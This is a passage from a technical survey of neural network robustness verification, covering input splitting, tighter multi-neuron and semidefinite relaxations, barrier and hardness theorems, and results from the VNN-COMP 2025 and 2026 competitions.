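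A large range of rotation angles has to be split into pieces, each with its own relaxation, because a tighter relaxation of the pixel values cannot solve the problem alone. A linear program needs a convex input set, and that set must include every average of the rotated images as well as the images themselves. Two rotated versions of a 3 can have an average that looks like an 8, which the classifier should not call a 3.

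Mohapatra and colleagues call this explicit splitting, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. They save time with implicit splitting, which divides each piece into sub-intervals. Each sub-interval has its own linear bounds on the pixels, but all the sub-intervals in a piece share one relaxation of the classifier.

Using 0.5° pieces, each divided into 100 sub-intervals, raised the proved angle on the convolutional network from 0.44° to 49.2°. A search over a grid of angles found the first errors at 54.6° on average, so little room for improvement remained. Both kinds of splitting were necessary. Ten sub-intervals without separate pieces reached only 1.4°. On a fully connected network, 0.5° pieces without sub-intervals proved nothing, while 2° pieces with 20 sub-intervals each reached 40°.

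Covering 50° in steps of 0.5° takes 100 verifier runs per image, which is practical because there is only one parameter. If brightness and contrast also varied, and each needed 100 pieces, a uniform grid would require a million runs.

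## Adding constraints across neurons: tighter programs and their cost

Splitting tightens the bounds by solving more programs. A verifier can also tighten them in a single program by adding inequalities that rule out some of the impossible values the triangle relaxation allows. These inequalities must connect variables that the relaxation treats separately, either the individual inputs of one neuron or several neurons in the same layer.

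### Using a neuron's separate inputs

The triangle limits a neuron's output h using only its pre-activation z. In the three-neuron network at ε = 1, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) and z₁ ranges from −1 to 3. At the corner (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1), z₁ and h₁ are both 1, but the triangle allows h₁ to be as large as 1.5. Any convex region in z₁ and h₁ that contains the ReLU's graph must allow this, because (1, 1.5) is halfway between (−1, 0) and (3, 3), both on that graph. A convex region in x₁, x₂ and h₁ can be exact at the corner, because a corner of the box is not halfway between any two other points of the box.

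In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived the smallest convex region for a neuron's output and its separate inputs, when those inputs range over a box. For h₁, two inequalities replace the slanted line of the triangle:

- h₁ ≤ 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1.5
- h₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5

It is enough to check them at the corners, because h₁ is a convex function of the inputs and the right-hand sides are linear.

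| Corner | True h₁ | Triangle's limit | First inequality | Second inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two inequalities are exact at all four corners. Their average is the triangle's slanted line, so they imply the old constraint.

The second neuron has the matching inequality h₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 1.5. Adding it to the first inequality for h₁ cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 3 ≤ 4. The true maximum is 4, while the triangles give a bound of 4.5. The third neuron is then stable, and the bound on the margin is exactly 2 without splitting. At other radii above 0.5, the same calculation bounds h₁ + h₂ by 2 + 2ε, which is also exact. The tighter program proves robustness for every ε below 1.2, while the triangle program does so only up to 0.967.

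### Exponentially many inequalities

The general formula uses the two ends of each input's range. Call the end that makes wᵢxᵢ smaller the low end and the other the high end. For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends. Whenever ℓ(I) is at least zero but adding one more input k to the set would make it negative, the following inequality is valid:

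h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ) + ℓ(I) × (xₖ − lowₖ)/(highₖ − lowₖ),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For h₁, ℓ is 3 with no inputs at their low ends, 1 with one and −1 with both. Taking I = {2} and k = 1 gives h₁ ≤ (x₂ + 1) + (x₁ + 1)/2, the first inequality above.

Each inequality corresponds to an edge of the box along which the pre-activation changes sign. A square has four edges, and z₁ changes sign along two of them. Boxes with more dimensions have more edges, and for d nonzero weights the number of inequalities can reach ⌈d/2⌉ × C(d, ⌈d/2⌉), where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. This maximum is 630 for a 3 × 3 filter on a single channel and about 7 × 10⁷⁷ for a second-layer neuron of the 2018 MNIST network, which has 256 inputs.

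No solver can list them all, but most have no effect on the solution. The method therefore starts with the triangles and adds inequalities only when the current solution violates them:

1. Solve the program.
2. For each neuron, compute how far each input lies along its range, from 0 at the low end to 1 at the high end.
3. Starting with the smallest of these fractions, add inputs to I for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above zero. The first input that would make it negative is k.
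4. If the solution violates the resulting inequality, add it to the program. Then solve again.

Step 3 finds the most violated inequality for the neuron. Sorting the neuron's n inputs does this in O(n log n) time, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that it can be done in linear time.

In the example, suppose the triangle program returns x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 2.25. For h₁, the fractions are 1 for x₁ and ½ for x₂, so x₂ enters I first and x₁ becomes k. The resulting inequality limits h₁ to 2, and the corresponding inequality for h₂ limits it to 2 as well, so the next solution is exact. If the solver instead returns the corner (1, 1), the first round corrects only h₂, the maximum stays at 4.5, and a second round is needed.

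### What the inequalities gained

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers. The first adds inequalities, in three rounds, to the linear program for every neuron. The second uses bound propagation. After one backward pass, it reconstructs the hidden neurons' values with a forward pass, uses them to find which slanted lines are too loose, replaces those lines, and runs the backward pass again.

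They used the test images and upper limits described earlier. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image.

| Network | Triangle program | Tighter program | Tighter propagation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 201, 51 s | 429, 137 s | 279, 9 s | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 223, 386 s | 384, 759 s | 269, 19 s | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 344, 218 s | 601, 403 s | 477, 25 s | 901 |
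| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 307, 2,825 s | 528, 3,451 s | 392, 57 s | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 242, 23 s | 436, 55 s | 274, 5 s | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743, 25 s | 771, 102 s | 691, 16 s | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373, 38 s | 398, 105 s | 390, 15 s | 482 |

The tighter program verified 1.7 to 2.1 times as many images as the triangle program on the fully connected networks, and 1.8 times as many on the small MNIST convolutional network. It took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long. (The paper's text gives 2.7 as the upper end, but its reported times for the large convolutional network give 4.1.) The extra solves are relatively fast because each starts from the previous solution.

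The propagation method may be the more useful of the two. On six of the seven networks, it verified more images than solving the triangle program exactly did, and in much less time. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it took about a minute per image instead of 47.

A large gap remained, partly because the relaxation is the tightest possible only if a neuron's inputs can vary independently over a box. That is true in the first layer, but from the second layer on, the inputs are outputs of other neurons and depend on each other. Splitting was also more effective than tightening on the small MNIST convolutional network, where β-CROWN later verified 727 images with ordinary triangles.

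### A dual solver with an active set

Tighter bounds can also make branch and bound faster, if computing them does not take too long. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) solved the dual of an equivalent relaxation on a GPU. This dual has exponentially many multipliers, one for each inequality, but their solver keeps almost all of them at zero. It begins with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and periodically adds to an "active set" the multipliers of the inequalities that the current solution violates most. Like the earlier dual methods, the solver can stop at any time with a valid bound.

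Convolutions require special code because each inequality uses only some of a neuron's inputs. The filter effectively changes from patch to patch, so a standard library routine cannot apply it.

On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training at ε = 5/255, the solver gave better average bounds than Gurobi did with one added inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. De Palma and colleagues then ran it inside BaBSR on the three CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier benchmark, which have 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of runs that timed out after one hour.

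| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, GPU | 827 s, 68,582, 19% | 534 s, 35,877, 12% | 253 s, 9,347, 4% |
| Active set, GPU | 422 s, 9,472, 7% | 170 s, 1,873, 3% | 227 s, 2,302, 2% |
| Gurobi with added inequalities | 949 s, 1,572, 15% | 762 s, 514, 6% | 800 s, 392, 2% |

On the Base network, the active-set method took almost four times as long per subproblem as the triangle method but needed a seventh as many subproblems. Gurobi needed even fewer, but it took about 0.6 seconds on each and was slower than both GPU methods.

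Running more solver iterations helped only up to a point. With 600 iterations instead of 100, and the triangle bounds reserved for easy subproblems, the average time on the Base network fell from 415 to 360 seconds. With 1,650 iterations, it rose to 463 seconds.

To estimate this trade-off, suppose that each split raises the bound by r on average. If a tighter method raises the bound by t over a looser one, it saves about t/r levels of splitting, which divides the number of subproblems by 2 to the power t/r. The tighter method is worth using if this factor is larger than the ratio of its time per subproblem to the looser method's. De Palma and colleagues used this rule to choose between loose and tight bounds during the search.

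### Relaxing groups of neurons together

Treating a neuron's inputs separately doesn't help if the neuron has only one input. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, x − ½) on the interval from −1 to 1 has a true maximum of ½. At x = ½, the triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU to reach 0.75 while the second is 0, so the linear program's maximum is 0.75. The error disappears if the relaxation describes the two ReLUs jointly.

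*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) proposed a relaxation for groups of k neurons in the same layer. The method first bounds sums and differences of the group's pre-activations. It then divides the region defined by these bounds into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. Every ReLU in the group is linear within each piece. The new inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains all the pieces.

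Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The task is to prove that h₁ + 2h₂ is at most 4. The triangles give a bound of 5. Relaxing the neurons together adds the inequality 2h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 2, which simplifies to h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, and h₂ is also at most 2, so the bound is 4. The separate-input inequalities also give 4 here.

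Finding the convex region takes exponential time in k, so Singh and colleagues computed it directly only for pairs and triples. They approximated it for groups of five by combining the inequalities for all ten triples in each group. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the volume of the box enclosing the ten outputs fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single neurons to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. The range of each output was about eight times narrower on average with triples than with single neurons.

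The number of images proved robust rose much less on large networks than on small ones:

| Network | Neurons | Bound propagation | With groups | Time with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 610 | 160 | 441 | 307 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 158 | 347 | 477 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 711 | 736 | 40 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 421 | 459 | 346 s |
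| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 243 | 245 | 91 s |

The method ran on a network with more than 100,000 neurons but verified only two more images there. The last three networks were trained for robustness, which left less room for improvement. The result for the 6 × 100 network is not entirely due to groups, because the verifier used an exact mixed-integer encoding for part of the calculation. A cleaner comparison used 100 images on the small MNIST convolutional network. The verifier verified 20 of them with single-neuron constraints and 35 with group constraints. Choosing the groups at random gave 34, so the choice of groups mattered little in this test.

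### Only a few neurons

In May 2026, Shmuel and Katz proposed adding joint inequalities for only two or three neurons. Their method scores each unstable neuron by how much fixing its state would narrow the bounds on the output, then takes the highest-scoring neurons from one layer. For each new inequality, it computes a valid constant under every combination of active and inactive states and keeps the loosest. There are four combinations of coefficient signs for two neurons and 20 for three.

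They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that searches through combinations of neuron states, and used it only before the first split. They compared it with ordinary bound propagation and with a version that creates inequalities for nearly all neurons. The table shows how many problems each method solved, by proof or counterexample, within 235 minutes.

| MNIST network | Problems | Bound propagation | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
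|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope below zero, where a standard ReLU is flat. Most of the improvement comes from the 8 × 100 network. The version with nearly all neurons usually ran out of time. It solved every problem on the bilinear network, but took 6,485 seconds on average, compared with 54 for the partial method.

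All six networks are fully connected, and the leaky ReLU networks in the first three rows have at most about 800 hidden neurons. The experiments compare the method only with other settings of Marabou. They do not test whether a few joint inequalities would help on convolutional networks or in a fast GPU verifier.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxation connects neurons through a matrix of products of pairs of variables. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that no linear combination of the variables can have a negative square.

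For the three-neuron network at ε = 1, let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the ReLU equation h² = hz for the two neurons gives

s² + d² = 2s(x₁ + 1) + 2dx₂.

Since (d − x₂)² cannot be negative, 2dx₂ ≤ d² + x₂² ≤ d² + 1. Therefore s² ≤ 2s(x₁ + 1) + 1 ≤ 4s + 1, so s is at most 2 + √5, or about 4.24. The same limit holds for the relaxed products, and a suitable matrix reaches it. The semidefinite bound therefore lies between the triangle program's 4.5 and the exact value of 4 given by the separate-input inequalities. It would raise the bound on the margin from −1 to about 1.64, which is enough to prove robustness.

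The semidefinite relaxation can also be tighter than the separate-input inequalities. If 100 ReLUs each have their own input, and the vector of inputs ranges over a ball of radius 1 around zero, the sum of the outputs is at most 10. Each input alone ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangles allow a sum of 55, and the separate-input inequalities don't lower this bound because each neuron has only one input. The semidefinite relaxation gives 10 because it limits the length of the output vector, as in the random networks.

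Computation limits the use of semidefinite methods. Singh and colleagues rejected them because they did not scale to the larger networks in their tests. De Palma and colleagues note that specialised dual solvers are much more efficient than general solvers for semidefinite relaxations, as they are for linear ones.

SDP-CROWN, a more recent method, avoids solving a semidefinite program. It uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive a linear bound for a whole layer, with one extra parameter per layer, and passes that bound backwards through the network as in ordinary bound propagation. Its experiments included networks with about 65,000 neurons. The method is designed for Euclidean balls, where a large change in one input leaves less room for changes in the others. A box limits each input separately, so the advantage does not carry over directly to the input sets in most of the benchmarks described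 here.

### A barrier for joint relaxations

Relaxing more neurons together tightens the bounds, so one might hope that a large enough group would make them exact. In their paper on multi-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues proved that this fails even if the relaxation describes every layer as tightly as a convex region can. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1:

1. The first layer computes u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5). It can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2). If both neurons are active, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the layer can never produce (1, 1).
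2. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| with four more ReLUs. The smallest value it can reach is 1. If both first-layer neurons are active, the result is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. If one of them is 0, its own term already contributes 1.
3. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the network's output would be 0.
4. The constraints for later layers cannot exclude this midpoint. They only describe what those layers do with the values they receive, and the real layers can process (1, 1) like any other pair.

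The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output weights by T makes the error at least T.

A relaxation that describes several consecutive layers together can solve this example. Mao and colleagues prevented this by inserting layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged. With enough of these, no group of layers that the relaxation describes together covers both halves of the network. This works for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, so even a relaxation that covers 99% of the layers at a time can have an arbitrarily large error. Describing all the layers together would be exact, but it would mean solving the original problem. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

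The padded networks are artificial, and a verifier could remove the extra layers. The theorem shows that no such relaxation is exact on every network, but it does not predict the error on a trained one. It also assumes that the relaxation handles a limited number of consecutive layers at a time, so it does not apply to a semidefinite program with one matrix for the entire network.

One way past the barrier is to split the input set. The joint relaxation is exact on any part whose image stays convex from layer to layer. In the example, three parts are enough: one where the first neuron is inactive, one where the second is inactive, and one where both are active. Mao and colleagues proved that joint relaxations never need more parts in the worst case than single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes need exponentially fewer. Their comparison assumes that a single-neuron verifier splits until every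 neuron is stable, but practical verifiers stop as soon as the margin is positive, so the saving may be smaller.

### Rewriting the network

The other way is to replace the network with an equivalent one that is easier to bound. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x − ½) also equals ½ − max(0, ½ − max(0, x)). Even interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 0 to ½ for the second form, while the triangle program gives a maximum of 0.75 for the first.

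Baader and colleagues had asked which functions have at least one network with exact bounds on every box. For piecewise linear functions of one input, the answer depends on the relaxation:

- Interval arithmetic can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|.
- The triangle can also be exact for every convex function. If the function has n linear pieces, it has n − 1 kinks, and the ReLU for each kink can open to the left or the right. All 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the resulting networks have exact bounds. With bound propagation that always uses h ≥ 0 as its lower line, only one network of this kind does.
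- Joint relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function, with a single hidden layer.

With two inputs, the triangle is already inexact for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of x and y. To prove this, Baader and colleagues take a region around a point where x = y, small enough that each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or does not switch. In that region, they can reduce any such network to y + h, where h = max(0, x − y), without loosening its bounds. The triangle is not exact for this reduced network, but the separate-input inequalities are. On the unit square, they include h ≤ 1 − y, which limits y + h to 1.

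These results are about exact bounds. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance on every box. Such a network may be very large, and the theorem does not imply that training would find it.

Mao and colleagues proved that any network can be rewritten so that joint relaxations are exact on a given input set. The new network adds layers that clip the output to its true range on that set. This is impractical, as they acknowledge, because it requires knowing the range in advance.

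They present this result as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but clipping the output works for those too. If f is the original output, with minimum m and maximum M on the input set, the network M − max(0, M − m − max(0, f − m)) equals f on that set, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range. This is consistent with the impossibility result for the triangle relaxation, which is about one network having exact bounds on every box, because the clipped network is built for a single input set.

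### Why a good approximation is also hard

The barrier theorems apply to particular kinds of relaxation. Results from complexity theory cover every method that runs in polynomial time, but they depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

The 3-SAT network described earlier shows why even an approximate bound is hard to guarantee. Its largest output is p/2 if the puzzle has a solution. If there is none, the output is at most p/2 − 1, assuming that each clause contains three different variables:

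1. Take any input and round each xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Some clause is then false, so before rounding its three parts had values a, b and c of at most ½ each.
2. The terms for these three variables fall short of their maximum by a + b + c.
3. The clause itself subtracts at least 1 − a − b − c. The total loss is therefore at least 1.

Let the margin be ½ − max(0, output − p/2 + 1). It is ½ everywhere if the puzzle has no solution, and falls to −½ at some input if it has one. A polynomial-time verifier whose bound was always less than 1 below the true minimum could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. Scaling the margin rules out any other fixed limit on the error in the same way. So unless P = NP, no relaxation solvable in polynomial time has a guaranteed limit on its error, whether it uses triangles, groups of neurons or semidefinite constraints.

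The two approximation results mentioned earlier, on the robust radius and on a network's largest output, also depend only on P ≠ NP. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture".

Some claims about running time relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Froese and colleagues used it in their 2025 paper on zonotope containment to conclude that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method for several verification problems. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation", so that conclusion has lost its support. The 2025 paper's NP-hardness proofs still stand. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not automatically give a fast verifier, because translating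 a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT adds many variables.

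## The annual verification competition: what sizes are verified now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers on common problems every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

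### The rules

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on Amazon's cloud, where teams choose among three machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer processors. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the machine with 32 processors and a 24-gigabyte GPU.

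A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns nothing. The tool NeuralSAT solved 89% of the 1,080 problems in a sentence-classification benchmark, but its 86 incorrect answers reduced its score there to zero. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. The VNN-COMP organisers' note on the 2025 results describes inputs that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the tools with and without a small tolerance, and only fifth and sixth place changed order. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴,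 the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

### Which tools use linear programming

α,β-CROWN came first in 2026 and solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. The table shows how these four and some of the other tools work. A zonotope is a box transformed by a linear map, and a star set is a polytope transformed in the same way.

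| Place | Tool | Main method | Linear or mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation on a GPU, branch and bound | Gurobi, for the mixed-integer encoding of smaller networks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Bound propagation and zonotopes, branch and bound on a GPU | Gurobi, for mixed-integer programs |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound, optional GPU | None listed |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logic-solver search combined with fast bounds | Gurobi, for linear programs |
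| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes on a GPU, splitting of inputs and neurons | None listed |
| 7 | Bright | Bound propagation on a GPU, branch and bound | Gurobi, for some subproblems |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes | HiGHS, for batches of linear programs |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets on ordinary processors | GLPK, for linear programs |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, gets its intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, the GPU method with optimised slopes, even when it passes the final problem to Gurobi. Gurobi's mixed-integer solver still solves linear programs internally, but α,β-CROWN avoids the two linear programs per hidden neuron that the 22 CPU-year experiment solved.

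n2v, which uses linear programs more directly, solved 67 of the 400 problems on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, all by finding counterexamples. It proved none of the properties within the limit of 100 seconds. This is weak evidence against linear programming itself, because n2v was new in 2026 and differs from the leading tools in many other ways. Vibecheck was also new. Its two developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

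### Results on convolutional image classifiers

The percentages below are shares of problems solved, by proof or counterexample. The time limits for VGG-16, certified training and MetaRoom are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Radius or change | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | One pixel to all pixels, radius not stated | 20 min | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
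| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Not stated | 100 s | 88.5% | 89.0% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Not stated | 100 s | 80.0% | 79.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| Certified training, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | Not stated | 3,072 for CIFAR-10 | 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 1/255 for Tiny ImageNet | 6 min | 63.3% | 55.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
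| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movements such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 3.5 min | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

These shares depend heavily on how the proposers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they removed images that plain bound propagation could already verify. For the certified-training benchmark of 60 problems, they deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, 21 of the 60 remained unsolved by any tool. On the full test sets of the same six networks, α,β-CROWN left only 5% of the images undecided after 1,000 seconds.

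### Why VGG-16 is within reach

In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that branch-and-bound verifiers were far from the scale of ImageNet. α,β-CROWN has now proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, a full-size ImageNet classifier.

The standard VGG-16 design has about 13.6 million ReLUs, almost all in its convolutional layers. If every pixel could change, using linear programs to compute all the intermediate bounds could take more than 20 million of them for a single image.

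When only one pixel changes, most of this work is unnecessary. With VGG-16's 3 × 3 filters, one pixel affects only 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer. The affected area grows with each layer and can span 13 of the 14 positions in each direction by the last convolutional layer, but most of the neurons are in the early layers, where the area is still small. Across all layers, one pixel can affect at most about 420,000 ReLUs, or 3% of the total. Every other ReLU has a single known value and needs neither bounds nor a triangle relaxation.

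α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on 15 of the problems and between 17 and 19 minutes on the other three. Vibecheck solved one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none. The three slow problems probably have the most changed pixels, but the results do not list the number for each problem. The benchmark description does not give a radius either, so even the slow proofs do not establish that verifiers can handle VGG-16 at a radius such as 2/255.

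### Size and difficulty

Other benchmarks separate the size of the network from the size of the input set more clearly:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Each input from −2 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped regions of the state space | 100% | 10% |
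| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Radius 1/255 | 61.5% | 35.0% |

PyRAT solved every problem on the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs and many zero weights. On the drone controller, which has 275 parameters, it found eight counterexamples but no proofs. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. These problems are hard partly because attention layers contain harder nonlinear functions than the ReLU, and partly because the proposers removed the easy images.

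The certified-training networks allow a closer comparison, because they have similar architectures and use only ReLUs. These are the results for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images:

| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven layers, wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
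| Seven layers | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Seven layers, wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The verifier decided almost every image at the larger radius of 8/255, leaving no more undecided than at the smaller radius, because each network had been trained for its own radius. The networks trained for 8/255 are easy to verify but misclassify more than 40% of ordinary images.

At 2/255, the wider network left more than twice as many images undecided. Its certified accuracy is lower, but it may still be the more robust network. If every undecided image were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network.

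A network can also become harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones in which some stable neurons have become unstable. Its 120 problems also include some with the original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT solved 78% and Bright 68%.

Even networks built from the logic puzzles used in the NP-hardness proof are not always hard to verify. One benchmark translates 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, into networks with one hidden layer. Four tools solved them all. Dedicated logic solvers handle random puzzles of this size easily, so the result does not conflict with worst-case hardness.

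### Limits of the comparison

Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count in the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in that track, including CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Stanley Bak, one of Vibecheck's developers, proposed VGG-16. Teams tune their tools to the benchmarks, although in 2025 they had to commit to their settings before the organisers published the final test problems.

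Many of the networks were trained to make proofs easier, including all six in the certified-training benchmark and the CIFAR-100 networks, which were trained with bound propagation. The results therefore do not indicate how verifiers would perform on ordinary classifiers of the same size at the same radius.

The organisers check counterexamples but not proofs, so a "safe" result may be unproven. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and can report "safe" when it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool received full marks on two benchmarks. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

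An incorrect proof could go unnoticed on the transformer benchmark. ACT, which finished tenth overall, answered "safe" on all 200 problems in under 1.5 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. The proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition results therefore cannot show whether ACT's other 77 answers are correct. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

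Readers also cannot tell from an unsolved problem whether the verifier needed tighter bounds or more time, since loose bounds can lead to a timeout. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never splits. It proved none of the properties on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or the certified-training networks. Its bounds may have been too loose, but it also ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN proved some of the same CIFAR-100 properties in under three seconds.
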